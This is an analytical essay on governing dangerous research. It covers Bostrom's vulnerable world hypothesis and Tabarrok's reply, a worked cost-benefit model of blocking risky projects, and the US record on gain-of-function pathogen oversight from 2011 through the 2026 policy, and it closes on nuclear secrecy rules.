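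Officials may also misjudge what kind of ignorance they face. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares two calculations by American nuclear physicists. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, physicists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists had believed that only the odds within their range were uncertain, but the yield fell outside it. Bostrom thinks we may count ourselves lucky that the mistake was in this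 calculation and not the earlier one.

The main bad outcomes of the influenza experiment, accidental escape and deliberate misuse, are already known, and most of the disagreement is about how likely they are. The agency therefore faces less uncertainty about this experiment than about the direction of science in general, which critics rightly say nobody can foresee.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far by luck, and we cannot uninvent a technology once we have it.

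Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

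Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Szilard could not explain to his colleagues why they should stop publishing without spreading the secret, but without an explanation they would have little reason to stop. A government would have to close physics departments without saying why, and some of the excluded students would work out the reason. Unlike the state in Hayek's argument, this government has the decisive fact, but it can hardly use it without revealing it.

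Bostrom thinks that stopping all research is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He has more hope for slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This requires some foreknowledge, which his simple urn metaphor rules out because the colour of each ball is a surprise. He therefore suggests that the balls may also differ in texture, and that texture may be correlated with colour, so feeling a ball gives a clue to its colour before it is drawn. His clearest examples of technologies to slow are cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, biological weapons, and any geoengineering that would let one person alter the climate. He would also be cautious about DNA synthesis machines, and would speed up methods for monitoring disease outbreaks.

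Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives reasons to doubt that the worst technologies would show signs of danger in advance. The idea behind the Hiroshima bomb, that two inert lumps of material could destroy a city if they came together fast enough, sounds absurd to anyone who does not know the physics. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said it would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its inhabitants have no reason to suspect that a spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight until they understand a good deal of chemistry, and that same knowledge makes starting the fire trivial.

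This objection does not apply when research is obviously dangerous before it is done, as with a proposal to make influenza spread more easily. But it does mean that a state could screen perfectly for known hazards and still allow research that leads to a catastrophic technology.

Bostrom therefore also considers a remedy that does not depend on predicting which technologies are dangerous. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious activity, and officers watch the flagged feeds. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1% of world output. He argues that a state would need something like it before a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys civilization, appears, because there might be only days or hours of warning. He expects that after the loss of a few major cities, the public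 would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

The panopticon requires the state to make every person on earth legible, in Scott's sense, at every moment, instead of predicting which discovery will be dangerous. Part of the original problem remains, because the software cannot flag someone holding glass, metal and a battery as a threat until somebody has specified that these materials can make a bomb.

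Bostrom offers no overall verdict on surveillance. He acknowledges that it could protect despots and that a world government could go wrong with no rival to replace it. He also describes much narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as requiring background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

### The reply to Bostrom

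In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 July 2022, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts for the sake of argument that the urn of possible inventions contains "black balls", technologies that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. He agrees that the ideal policy would hold back harmful technologies until defences existed and hold back nothing else, but he argues that no government could carry it out.

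To block dangerous research before it is done, a regulator would have to identify it accurately. One who often confuses safe research with dangerous research will slow down defences and speed up dangers, and the effects will tend to cancel out. The rules would also have to be narrow, because a regulator can identify the right hazard and still restrict useful work. Rules against nuclear weapons may slow down nuclear power, and those against biological weapons may slow down biosafety research. Tabarrok compares technologies to balls, and a broad rule to setting aside a large handful to get rid of one, when the handful may include the antidote.

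He adds that not everyone would obey a ban. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, General Electric and Hitachi would comply and North Korea would not, which could leave the technology mostly with its worst users. This is a serious point about weapons, but it carries less weight with accidents. A university that follows every rule is less likely than a rogue state to release a virus on purpose, but a faulty freezer could still cause an accidental release.

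Tabarrok would rather have more inventors working faster, because he thinks most dangers have an antidote somewhere in the urn and drawing several balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. Drawing several at once does help, but the effect may be very small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If we draw them one at a time, the antidote comes before the black ball half the time. The chance that it comes before or with the black ball is 50.5% if we draw in pairs, and only 54.5% if we draw ten at a time. His argument about speed is stronger. If a danger will appear in year 10 and its antidote in year 30, doubling the pace of all research cuts the gap from twenty years to ten.

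Two objections from readers who commented on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* seem right. The first is that the essay treats the panopticon as Bostrom's recommendation, when he mostly analyses it. The second is that an antidote protects no one until people have made and distributed it. A terrorist needs to release a virus only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach almost everybody. Tabarrok answered that an invention should count as an antidote only if it is cheap enough to do the job, so a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. Defining antidotes this way saves the argument but makes it less obvious that every danger has one.

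In the same exchange he granted that we have some idea in advance which technologies look dangerous, but he worries more that governments do not act on what they know. Economists have long condemned farm subsidies, he says, yet almost every country still pays them. His complaint is about incentives, so it would apply even to a better-informed government.

Tabarrok is more open to moderate controls than his essay's title suggests. He accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and thinks somewhat stricter international policing of risky technologies could collect "low-hanging fruit" without the dangers of a world state. He would also rather have governments speed up beneficial technologies than ban dangerous ones. He argues that most technologies benefit people who never pay for them, so even a government that chose at random what to fund could do some good. He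 doubts that lobbying for state-enforced controls is a good use of anyone's time, but he and Bostrom don't disagree much about what a sensible government might do next year.

### A worked example

When dangerous proposals are rare, even an accurate review can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose an agency receives 1,010 proposals, of which 10 are dangerous. Its reviewers flag 8 of the dangerous ones and 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Most agencies could not expect to do this well, yet only 8 of the 58 flagged proposals, or 14%, are dangerous. Any researcher whose project the agency blocks can truthfully say that it was probably harmless.

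Blocking all 58 projects may still be the right policy. Let *H* be the value to society of a harmless project and *D* the expected harm from a dangerous one. Blocking prevents 8*D* of harm and loses 50*H* of value, so it is worthwhile if *D* is more than 6.25 times *H*. This threshold rises as dangerous projects become rarer. If there were only one among the 1,000 harmless projects, and reviewers still had an 80% chance of catching it, *D* would have to be more than 62.5 times *H*.

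Even a project that could cause an epidemic may fall short of a ratio of 6.25, because *D* is an expected cost, which depends on the odds. If an experiment has one chance in 10,000 of causing an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage, *D* is $100 million. Against harmless projects worth $5 million each, the ratio is 20 and the agency should block. If the chance is one in a million, *D* is $1 million, the ratio is 0.2, and the agency should let everything through. Reviewers therefore have to estimate roughly how likely a project is to cause an epidemic, not just label it dangerous, and they have to do this for a virus that does not exist yet.

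Experience does little to help agencies judge which research is dangerous. An agency that blocks a project never learns whether it would have done harm, and a dangerous project that the agency misses will usually cause no accident. The agency may therefore think that it catches 8 out of 10 dangerous projects when it catches only 4.

Suppose some of the 50 harmless projects are defences, such as vaccines. Let *g* be the share of the harm from dangerous projects that these defences would have prevented if the review had not blocked them. Without the review, all 10 dangerous projects go ahead, but the defences reduce the harm to 10*D*(1 − *g*). With the review, only the 2 dangerous projects it missed go ahead, but they do the full 2*D* of harm because the defences are blocked. The review therefore reduces harm by (8 − 10*g*)*D*, and it still loses the 50*H*.

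If *g* is 20%, *D* has to be more than 8.3 times *H*. If *g* is 80%, blocking is never worthwhile, however great the danger, because a worse danger also makes the lost defences more valuable. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to ignore wrongly blocked projects.

The review saves less when some countries ignore the agency. Suppose another 10 dangerous projects are under way in those countries. The agency cannot stop them, but the blocked defences would have worked against them too, so the review now saves only (8 − 20*g*)*D*.

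| Share of harm the blocked defences would have prevented | Blocking pays if *D*/*H* exceeds (everyone obeys) | Blocking pays if *D*/*H* exceeds (10 more dangerous projects elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 40% | 12.5 | never pays |
| 60% | 25 | never pays |
| 80% | never pays | never pays |

A great deal then turns on whether reviewers can tell a defence from a danger. Suppose that all defensive research together would prevent half the harm. If reviewers flag defences no more often than other harmless work, they block 5% of them, *g* is 2.5%, and the threshold with full obedience barely moves, from 6.25 to about 6.5. But vaccine researchers often handle the same viruses as everyone else, and a rule that catches any work with those viruses might block half the defences. The threshold would then be about 9, or about 17 with the foreign projects. Tabarrok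 is therefore right to worry about imprecise rules, and his argument is weak against reviewers who read each proposal and understand it. (Some proposals are hard to classify even then. The ferret experiment is dangerous, and its author presents it as a defence.)

The agency can also allow a project on conditions. Suppose it makes all 58 flagged projects move to a safer laboratory, which reduces the value of each harmless one by a tenth and halves the expected harm from each dangerous one. This prevents 4*D* of expected harm and loses 5*H* of value, so the benefit outweighs the loss when *D* is more than 1.25 times *H*, and the work on defences still goes ahead. An agency that judges badly should therefore usually prefer conditions to bans, although a safer laboratory does not reduce the danger from a published method. American officials have had to choose between bans and conditions for real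 pathogen projects.

### Waiting when nobody knows

Defenders of precaution think that such calculations only hide guesswork when nobody knows the odds, and perhaps not even the possible outcomes. They would have us avoid what we could not undo. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. According to the encyclopaedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, such wording is meant to stop a technology's advocates from delaying legislation until there is irrefutable evidence of harm. It does not demand proof of safety before anything may change, though stricter versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on the developer.

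The best argument for precaution comes from the economics of options. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one choice is irreversible and we expect to learn more, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Suppose that publishing a laboratory method would bring benefits worth 10, with a 10% chance of harm worth 80. An ordinary analysis would favor publishing now, which is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average. Now suppose that a year's study would settle whether the method is harmful, and that the delay would reduce the benefits to 9. An agency that waited could publish only if the method was safe, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 on average, about four times as much as publishing now.

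When the risks are truly unknown, nobody has these numbers, but the agency can still publish withheld research later, whereas it cannot make published research secret again. Delay may also allow time to develop a defence before publication.

The International Center for Law & Economics uses the same reasoning against early rules, because they are also hard to undo. So the argument for keeping options open favours neither side until we know which mistake would be harder to reverse. An epidemic cannot be undone, whereas legislators can repeal a ban on an experiment, although the young researchers who left the field may not come back.

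The main objection to precaution is that delay has its own risks, and the harm may be just as irreversible. Bostrom supposes that the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed another ten years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted very much to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany might not, and that Hitler would end up with the only atomic bombs. Since both waiting and proceeding risked an irreversible catastrophe, a rule against taking such risks could not have settled the choice.

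Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including regulation and doing nothing. It would forbid both running the influenza experiment, which might start an epidemic, and refusing it, which might leave health officials unable to spot one. To choose between them, the agency has to compare how likely these harms are, a comparison the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

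The case for precaution is stronger when its defenders make more limited claims. In the example, the value of waiting came entirely from the year's study. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting is worth 9 − 8 = 1, which is less than publishing at once, and the agency has in effect imposed a ban without admitting it. Before it delays the influenza experiment, the agency should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, how long that will take, and whether somebody else will do the work in the meantime. Oppenheimer had good answers to these questions in 1942. He could learn what he needed from calculations, and no bomb would be ready to test for another three years, so checking Teller's fear delayed nothing.

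## Oversight of dangerous pathogen research in the United States, 2011 to 2026

In 2011, American officials had to deal with actual ferret experiments that two teams had already completed. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird influenza virus so that it passed between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds, and it hardly ever spread between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. No federal rule at the time required it to ask beforehand whether someone could misuse the results.

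NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security experts, whether journals should publish the two papers. The board had to judge how much the papers would help someone who wanted to make the virus, and how much they would help health officials watching for dangerous wild strains. It also had to guess whether a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread between people, which nobody could test. In December 2011 it advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Influenza researchers soon voluntarily halted their H5N1 work, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they did not resume it until January 2013.

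In March 2012 the board met Fouchier and Kawaoka, read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Many people had thought Fouchier's virus was much deadlier to ferrets than it was, and he corrected them. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies assess biological weapons, thinks analysts would have learned things about this research from site visits that they could not learn from the manuscripts. A scientific paper describes the steps that worked but rarely mentions how many attempts failed, or which step depended on a technician with years of practice, though these largely determine whether a stranger could repeat the work from the text. This is the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described,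 and a state can get some of it by sending people to look. The board's reversal partly supports Vogel, because a conversation cleared up a mistake that the first manuscript had not prevented. But the board could not have learned from any visit how the virus would behave in people.

The benefits were also hard to judge, and experts still disagree about them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed eight experts about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The disputed experiments are those that could make a pathogen more dangerous. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that seven of the eight said such work had advanced scientific knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. H5N1 has since reached American dairy cattle, and researchers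 are searching its genes for changes that would let it spread between people. The ferret studies were expected to help with this kind of search, though some of GAO's written sources express doubt that such studies help to predict outbreaks at all.

### What a list of pathogens can do

In March 2012 the government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern, legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered a project if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and seemed likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the pathogen spread more easily. Officials could often tell from a grant's title whether a project used a listed pathogen. Predicting a project's effects took judgement, but was necessary only for the few projects that used something on the list.

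In September 2014 the government told universities with federal funding to do this screening themselves. Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office said that scientists know their research best, and that new concerns may arise after the government's own review, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*. Hayek might have agreed with this reasoning. Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found a handful that needed special attention.

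The list was out of date. *US issues new rules for university germ research* (Associated Press, 2014) noted that it omitted SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks in the previous dozen years.

The government had borrowed the method from its older rules on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that it considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. After the anthrax letters to politicians and journalists, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that require laboratories to register before they hold a select agent and require their staff to pass a background check. These rules are legally binding regardless of who funds the work, whereas most other American oversight of pathogens works through conditions on federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes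 the select agent programme as a partial exception to the country's lack of an overarching law on laboratory safety.

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments manage security risks in science, objects to list-based rules even if the missing viruses are added. He argues that such rules treat knowledge as separable pieces, as if officials could pick out the dangerous ones. But a result may be dangerous only in combination with something else that people know. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control pest mice created a strain of mousepox that defeated vaccination. Mousepox does not infect people, but people worried that terrorists might do something similar to smallpox, and one of GAO's sources still raises that concern. An official with a list of human pathogens would have had no reason to look at the project.

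Evans is right about this, but a researcher can at least tell before she starts whether a list covers her work, and neither she nor an official can easily interpret it to suit themselves. A rule that took account of everything else people know would lose both advantages.

The select agent rules are also among the few controls whose burden on research has been measured. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, using a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not cover as a control. Output had grown since 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen with the hospital bacterium, and the research funding spent per paper rose two- to fivefold. The rules may not have caused all of this. The government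 greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters, and a field whose budget grows that suddenly will spend some of it on new buildings and inexperienced researchers. Still, the study shows that a state can learn something about what its controls displace, although this evidence took eight years to arrive.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, the federal government learned of three safety failures in its own laboratories. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have breathed in live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. Forgotten vials of smallpox, decades old, turned up in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus. The CDC had also sent another federal laboratory an influenza sample contaminated with H5N1, and the CDC director learned of it about six weeks after the recipients reported the contamination.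 The government owned these laboratories and was legally entitled to the information, but its staff had not reported it to their superiors.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful. The officials who wrote the pause only had to name three kinds of virus and two kinds of effect, not judge individual experiments. But the wording also covered some work that adapted MERS to mice so that researchers could test vaccines on them, and NIH later let some of the affected projects resume. The Scientific American editorial *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent* argued that some experiments are too dangerous to justify. The government had planned a year of deliberation, but the pause lasted three years.

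Much of the deliberation was about the chance of an accident. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, taking account of the precautions in his own laboratory, estimated that the work there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. In the worked example of a funding agency, a hundredfold difference was enough to change which decision was right.

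NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to make an independent assessment. Gryphon concluded that the records of human error in laboratories were too poor to show how often accidents would infect anyone, so it mostly compared the risks of different experiments. According to the magazine Undark, some experts think a reliable estimate is impossible with existing data.

Some of this ignorance was avoidable. Each laboratory knew about many of its own accidents, but nobody had collected the records in a form that would let analysts calculate an accident rate. GAO has repeatedly recommended that one federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones. The government had not acted on this recommendation by December 2025.

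### Three referrals in five years

When the pause ended in December 2017, the health department began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. NIH and the department's other agencies had to identify projects reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", which is roughly a pathogen that could already spread widely and kill many people, and that someone has made more contagious or deadly. A department panel would then weigh the risks and benefits.

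The agencies referred three projects in about five years. Outsiders could not tell whether the number was low because few researchers do such work or because the agencies were missing dangerous proposals. The panel consisted entirely of government experts whose names were not public, according to CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that critics complained that reviews were held largely in secret and that the framework did not cover work without government funding. The framework also left the first decision to the agency considering funding the project, which knew the proposal well but had a reason to avoid delay.

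An audit shows how NIH used this discretion. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (2023) examined three NIH awards, worth about $8.0 million, to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that studied viruses in wild animals. EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million of this money to eight other organisations, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

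NIH had seen that the research might be risky, but it did not refer the project to the department because it decided that the work was not reasonably anticipated to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. It added a special condition to EcoHealth's awards that set benchmarks for virus growth. EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year of one grant was late, and NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after the due date. After reading the report, NIH concluded that virus growth in one experiment had met the benchmarks and that EcoHealth should have notified NIH immediately.

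EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and that the experiment showed enhanced growth. The auditors found no evidence that EcoHealth had fully uploaded the report on time, and did not judge the science. They also found that the Wuhan institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, and that EcoHealth could not obtain the institute's scientific records.

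The origin of COVID-19 is disputed. The literature GAO reviewed did not identify any outbreak that definitely came from gain-of-function research of concern. One of GAO's eight experts thought such research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another considered a laboratory accident one plausible explanation among several. The audit's findings do not depend on the virus's origin. NIH failed to press for the report, and the Wuhan records were inaccessible.

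In 2023 GAO asked the health department to develop standard terms for identifying proposals that need review, and to tell the public more about who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had done neither. (It is not always so slow. Over a decade GAO made 58 recommendations on pathogen research to the department and other agencies, and they had carried out all but nine.)

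### The suspensions of 2025

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged the rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens and extended the list of agents well beyond 15. Reviewers would see more experiments than before, but fewer than under an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Researchers and their universities would make the first judgement, and the government gave them a year to prepare.

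On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to write a replacement policy within 120 days. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, liked much of the order. In an article in *Science*, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he said he would have been "95% supportive" if an earlier administration had written it, but he worried about how this one would carry it out.

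The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

Meanwhile NIH had to apply the order without a finished policy. It searched its own grants and gave institutions until 30 June 2025 to look for dangerous projects it had missed, according to a notice from the University of Maine. It then suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that involved tuberculosis. A letter from NIH's deputy director to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

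Tuberculosis was a surprising target because researchers do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous epidemic. It spreads slowly, and antibiotics can cure it. NIH also stopped projects that used no pathogen and studied only the antibodies the immune system uses to fight deadly viruses, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of reporting by the journal *Science*.

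NIH's reviewers had the means to identify harmless projects. Textbooks explain how tuberculosis spreads, and NIH employs people who wrote some of them. An antibody study is even easier to recognise as harmless. NIH could reply that tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, that a strain resistant to every drug would be a disaster, and that any screening for rare dangers will stop a lot of harmless work. But that would be a reasonable excuse only if reviewers had no way of telling which projects were harmless.

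### Seven prohibited outcomes

The replacement carries the date 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal money may not pay for research on a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful;
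2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that has died out or that people have eradicated.

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or large losses to farm trade.

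The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, although officials call this a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. The government removed the list of pathogens and replaced review of the listed experiments with a ban. The change partly answers Evans. The mousepox study would probably come under the new policy, which covers agents that harm animals and counts dangerous information as a possible consequence. Without a list of pathogens, SARS and MERS could not be omitted by mistake.

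Without the list, however, reviewers have to know much more. Officials could once dismiss most projects because they used nothing on the list. Now almost any microbe that can cause disease may count, so someone has to predict what each experiment will do and how bad that would be for society. If there is a "substantial risk" of a prohibited outcome, the government may not fund the work. If the outcome is only possible, the work may go ahead once an independent panel has recommended it. Experiments that experts consider "highly unlikely" to have the outcome need no review. The policy does not specify how probable an outcome must be to count as a "substantial risk", although this determines whether a project is banned or permitted. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the possible benefit for vaccines and treatments, but does not explain how.

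ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, however, Reardon (2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The result depends largely on how officials read a few phrases. Reading "substantial risk" as more likely than not would let a great deal of worrying research pass, while reading it as a chance of a few per cent might stop ordinary work on drug resistance.

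Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy was meant to discourage research on infectious disease in general. Her stronger objection, which Huxiu also reports, is that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will show, because they run it to find out. The American Society for Microbiology supports a "robust oversight process" but objects that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM 2026).

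Under the policy, a scientist whose research unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Requiring her to notice a danger is more reasonable than requiring her to foresee it. But the rule works only if someone reports promptly and someone else reads the report. EcoHealth's awards had already carried a special condition of their own.

Researchers also make the first classification, in a signed statement that their university certifies. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous work can lose her federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The researcher knows the experiment best, but she also has the most to lose from calling it dangerous. The funding agency checks her statement, and the independent panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say that their work is not covered.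 An audit can catch a lie, but it is less likely to catch an honest mistake about a result that nobody expected.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, describes the panel as ending a system in which funding agencies reviewed their own work. The panel is a real improvement on the 2017 arrangement. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, their names will be public, and they should normally reach a recommendation within 90 days. But the agency still makes the final decision, and except in audits, the panel sees only projects that a researcher or an agency has already flagged.

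The policy mostly does not apply to private laboratories. A university that receives federal life-science funding must also report dangerous projects funded by other sources, but a company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping such research nationwide would require a new law. The policy also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will instead monitor the overlap between biology and artificial intelligence.

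Scientists will not know what the policy means in practice until funding agencies explain it. The agencies had 120 days to send guidance to research institutions, a deadline of 17 November 2026 if counted from the date on the document. In early September NIH still said on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that the suspended research would stay paused until NIH had set its requirements. The law firm Jones Day (2026) published a short summary of the policy in a newsletter dated 17 November and did not mention any guidance, but it may have left it out for brevity.

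That autumn, companies that make DNA to order also had to use judgement in place of a list before officials had told them how. From 13 October they had to screen orders for what a sequence does, whereas before they had looked for sequences that resembled something on a government list. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

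### Which kinds of failure these were

Nobody has established that any of these lapses caused an epidemic. Officials overlooked dangerous work, stopped harmless work or acted late, and these are the failures to explain.

Lack of knowledge was central to the dispute from the beginning. In 2011, nobody knew, or could safely find out, whether the altered influenza virus would spread between people. In 2014, nobody could say whether Lipsitch or Fouchier was closer to the truth about accidents. A more capable agency would have lacked this knowledge too, as would a market or a profession, so Hayek's critique of the state applies here to all of them.

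Most of the inspector general's findings, by contrast, concerned information that existed and that NIH had a right to. NIH gives out more than $30 billion in grants a year, but that is a weak excuse for losing track of this late report, which stood out because NIH had attached a special condition to the award in response to its risk. The forgotten smallpox vials are easier to excuse, since nobody knew there was anything to look for. Accident records fall in between. No single official had them, but the government could have required laboratories to submit them, and GAO had asked it to set up a body that could have used them.

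The tuberculosis suspensions look more like a case of the state acting against what it knew. Officials may simply have applied the wording of the order and not felt free to depart from it, in which case the fault was in the drafting. Neither explanation involves information that was hard to get. The same is true of the unanswered recommendations of 2023 and probably of the missed deadline of 2025.

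More knowledge would have helped very little where the problem was a lack of power. EcoHealth knew that it needed the Wuhan institute's records but could not make the institute hand them over. The White House knows, and acknowledges in a footnote, that private laboratories can do what it has forbidden federally funded ones to do.

The knowledge problem is therefore a good explanation for the difficulty of estimating the odds of an epidemic, but a poor one for NIH's failure to follow up on a progress report. The 2026 policy is meant to bring closer scrutiny from officials through audits, a public panel and a duty to report within a day. But it also drops the list of pathogens, which makes far more decisions depend on predicting the results of experiments, the task reviewers have been least able to do since 2011.

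## Secrecy and classification in nuclear, biological and cryptographic research

A state that cannot predict what an experiment will show can instead let the work go ahead and keep the results secret. Officials can then see a result before deciding how dangerous it is. But they also have to keep it from spreading, which can be much harder than stopping an experiment.

Under the ordinary American rules, information becomes secret when an authorised official decides that its release would damage national security. Anyone who wants to read it then needs a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires it. According to the National Academies' *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*, part of a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, thousands of officials have the authority to classify. They work from detailed guides, but have to rely more on judgement as questions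 get further from specific facts. Except for nuclear weapons and patents, the rules cover only work that the government does itself or pays for on terms that allow classification.

An official who classifies a fact assumes that it matters, that the country's enemies do not already have it, and that she would find out if it leaked. She can be wrong about any of this. David Kay, in *Genetically Engineered Bioweapons*, a talk from 2002, recalled that a Soviet scientist had openly published a technique with a use in thermonuclear weapons. The Soviet censor had not understood what it was for, and American officials kept the same technique classified until well into the 1970s. (Kay, a former weapons inspector, gave no source for the story.)

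A secret may therefore reach the enemy anyway. It may also fail to reach people on the state's own side who need it, and tighter rules against leaks will make this more common. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate power. All of it was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it. As the government read the Act, a physicist working at home with his own money could produce a secret he had no right to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the rule.

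A rule that makes information secret by default relieves officials of having to spot each dangerous fact as it appears. They only need to recognise which facts are safe to release, and if they are too cautious, something harmless stays secret. But the rule still depends on the government hearing about a discovery made outside its laboratories before the discoverer tells anyone else.

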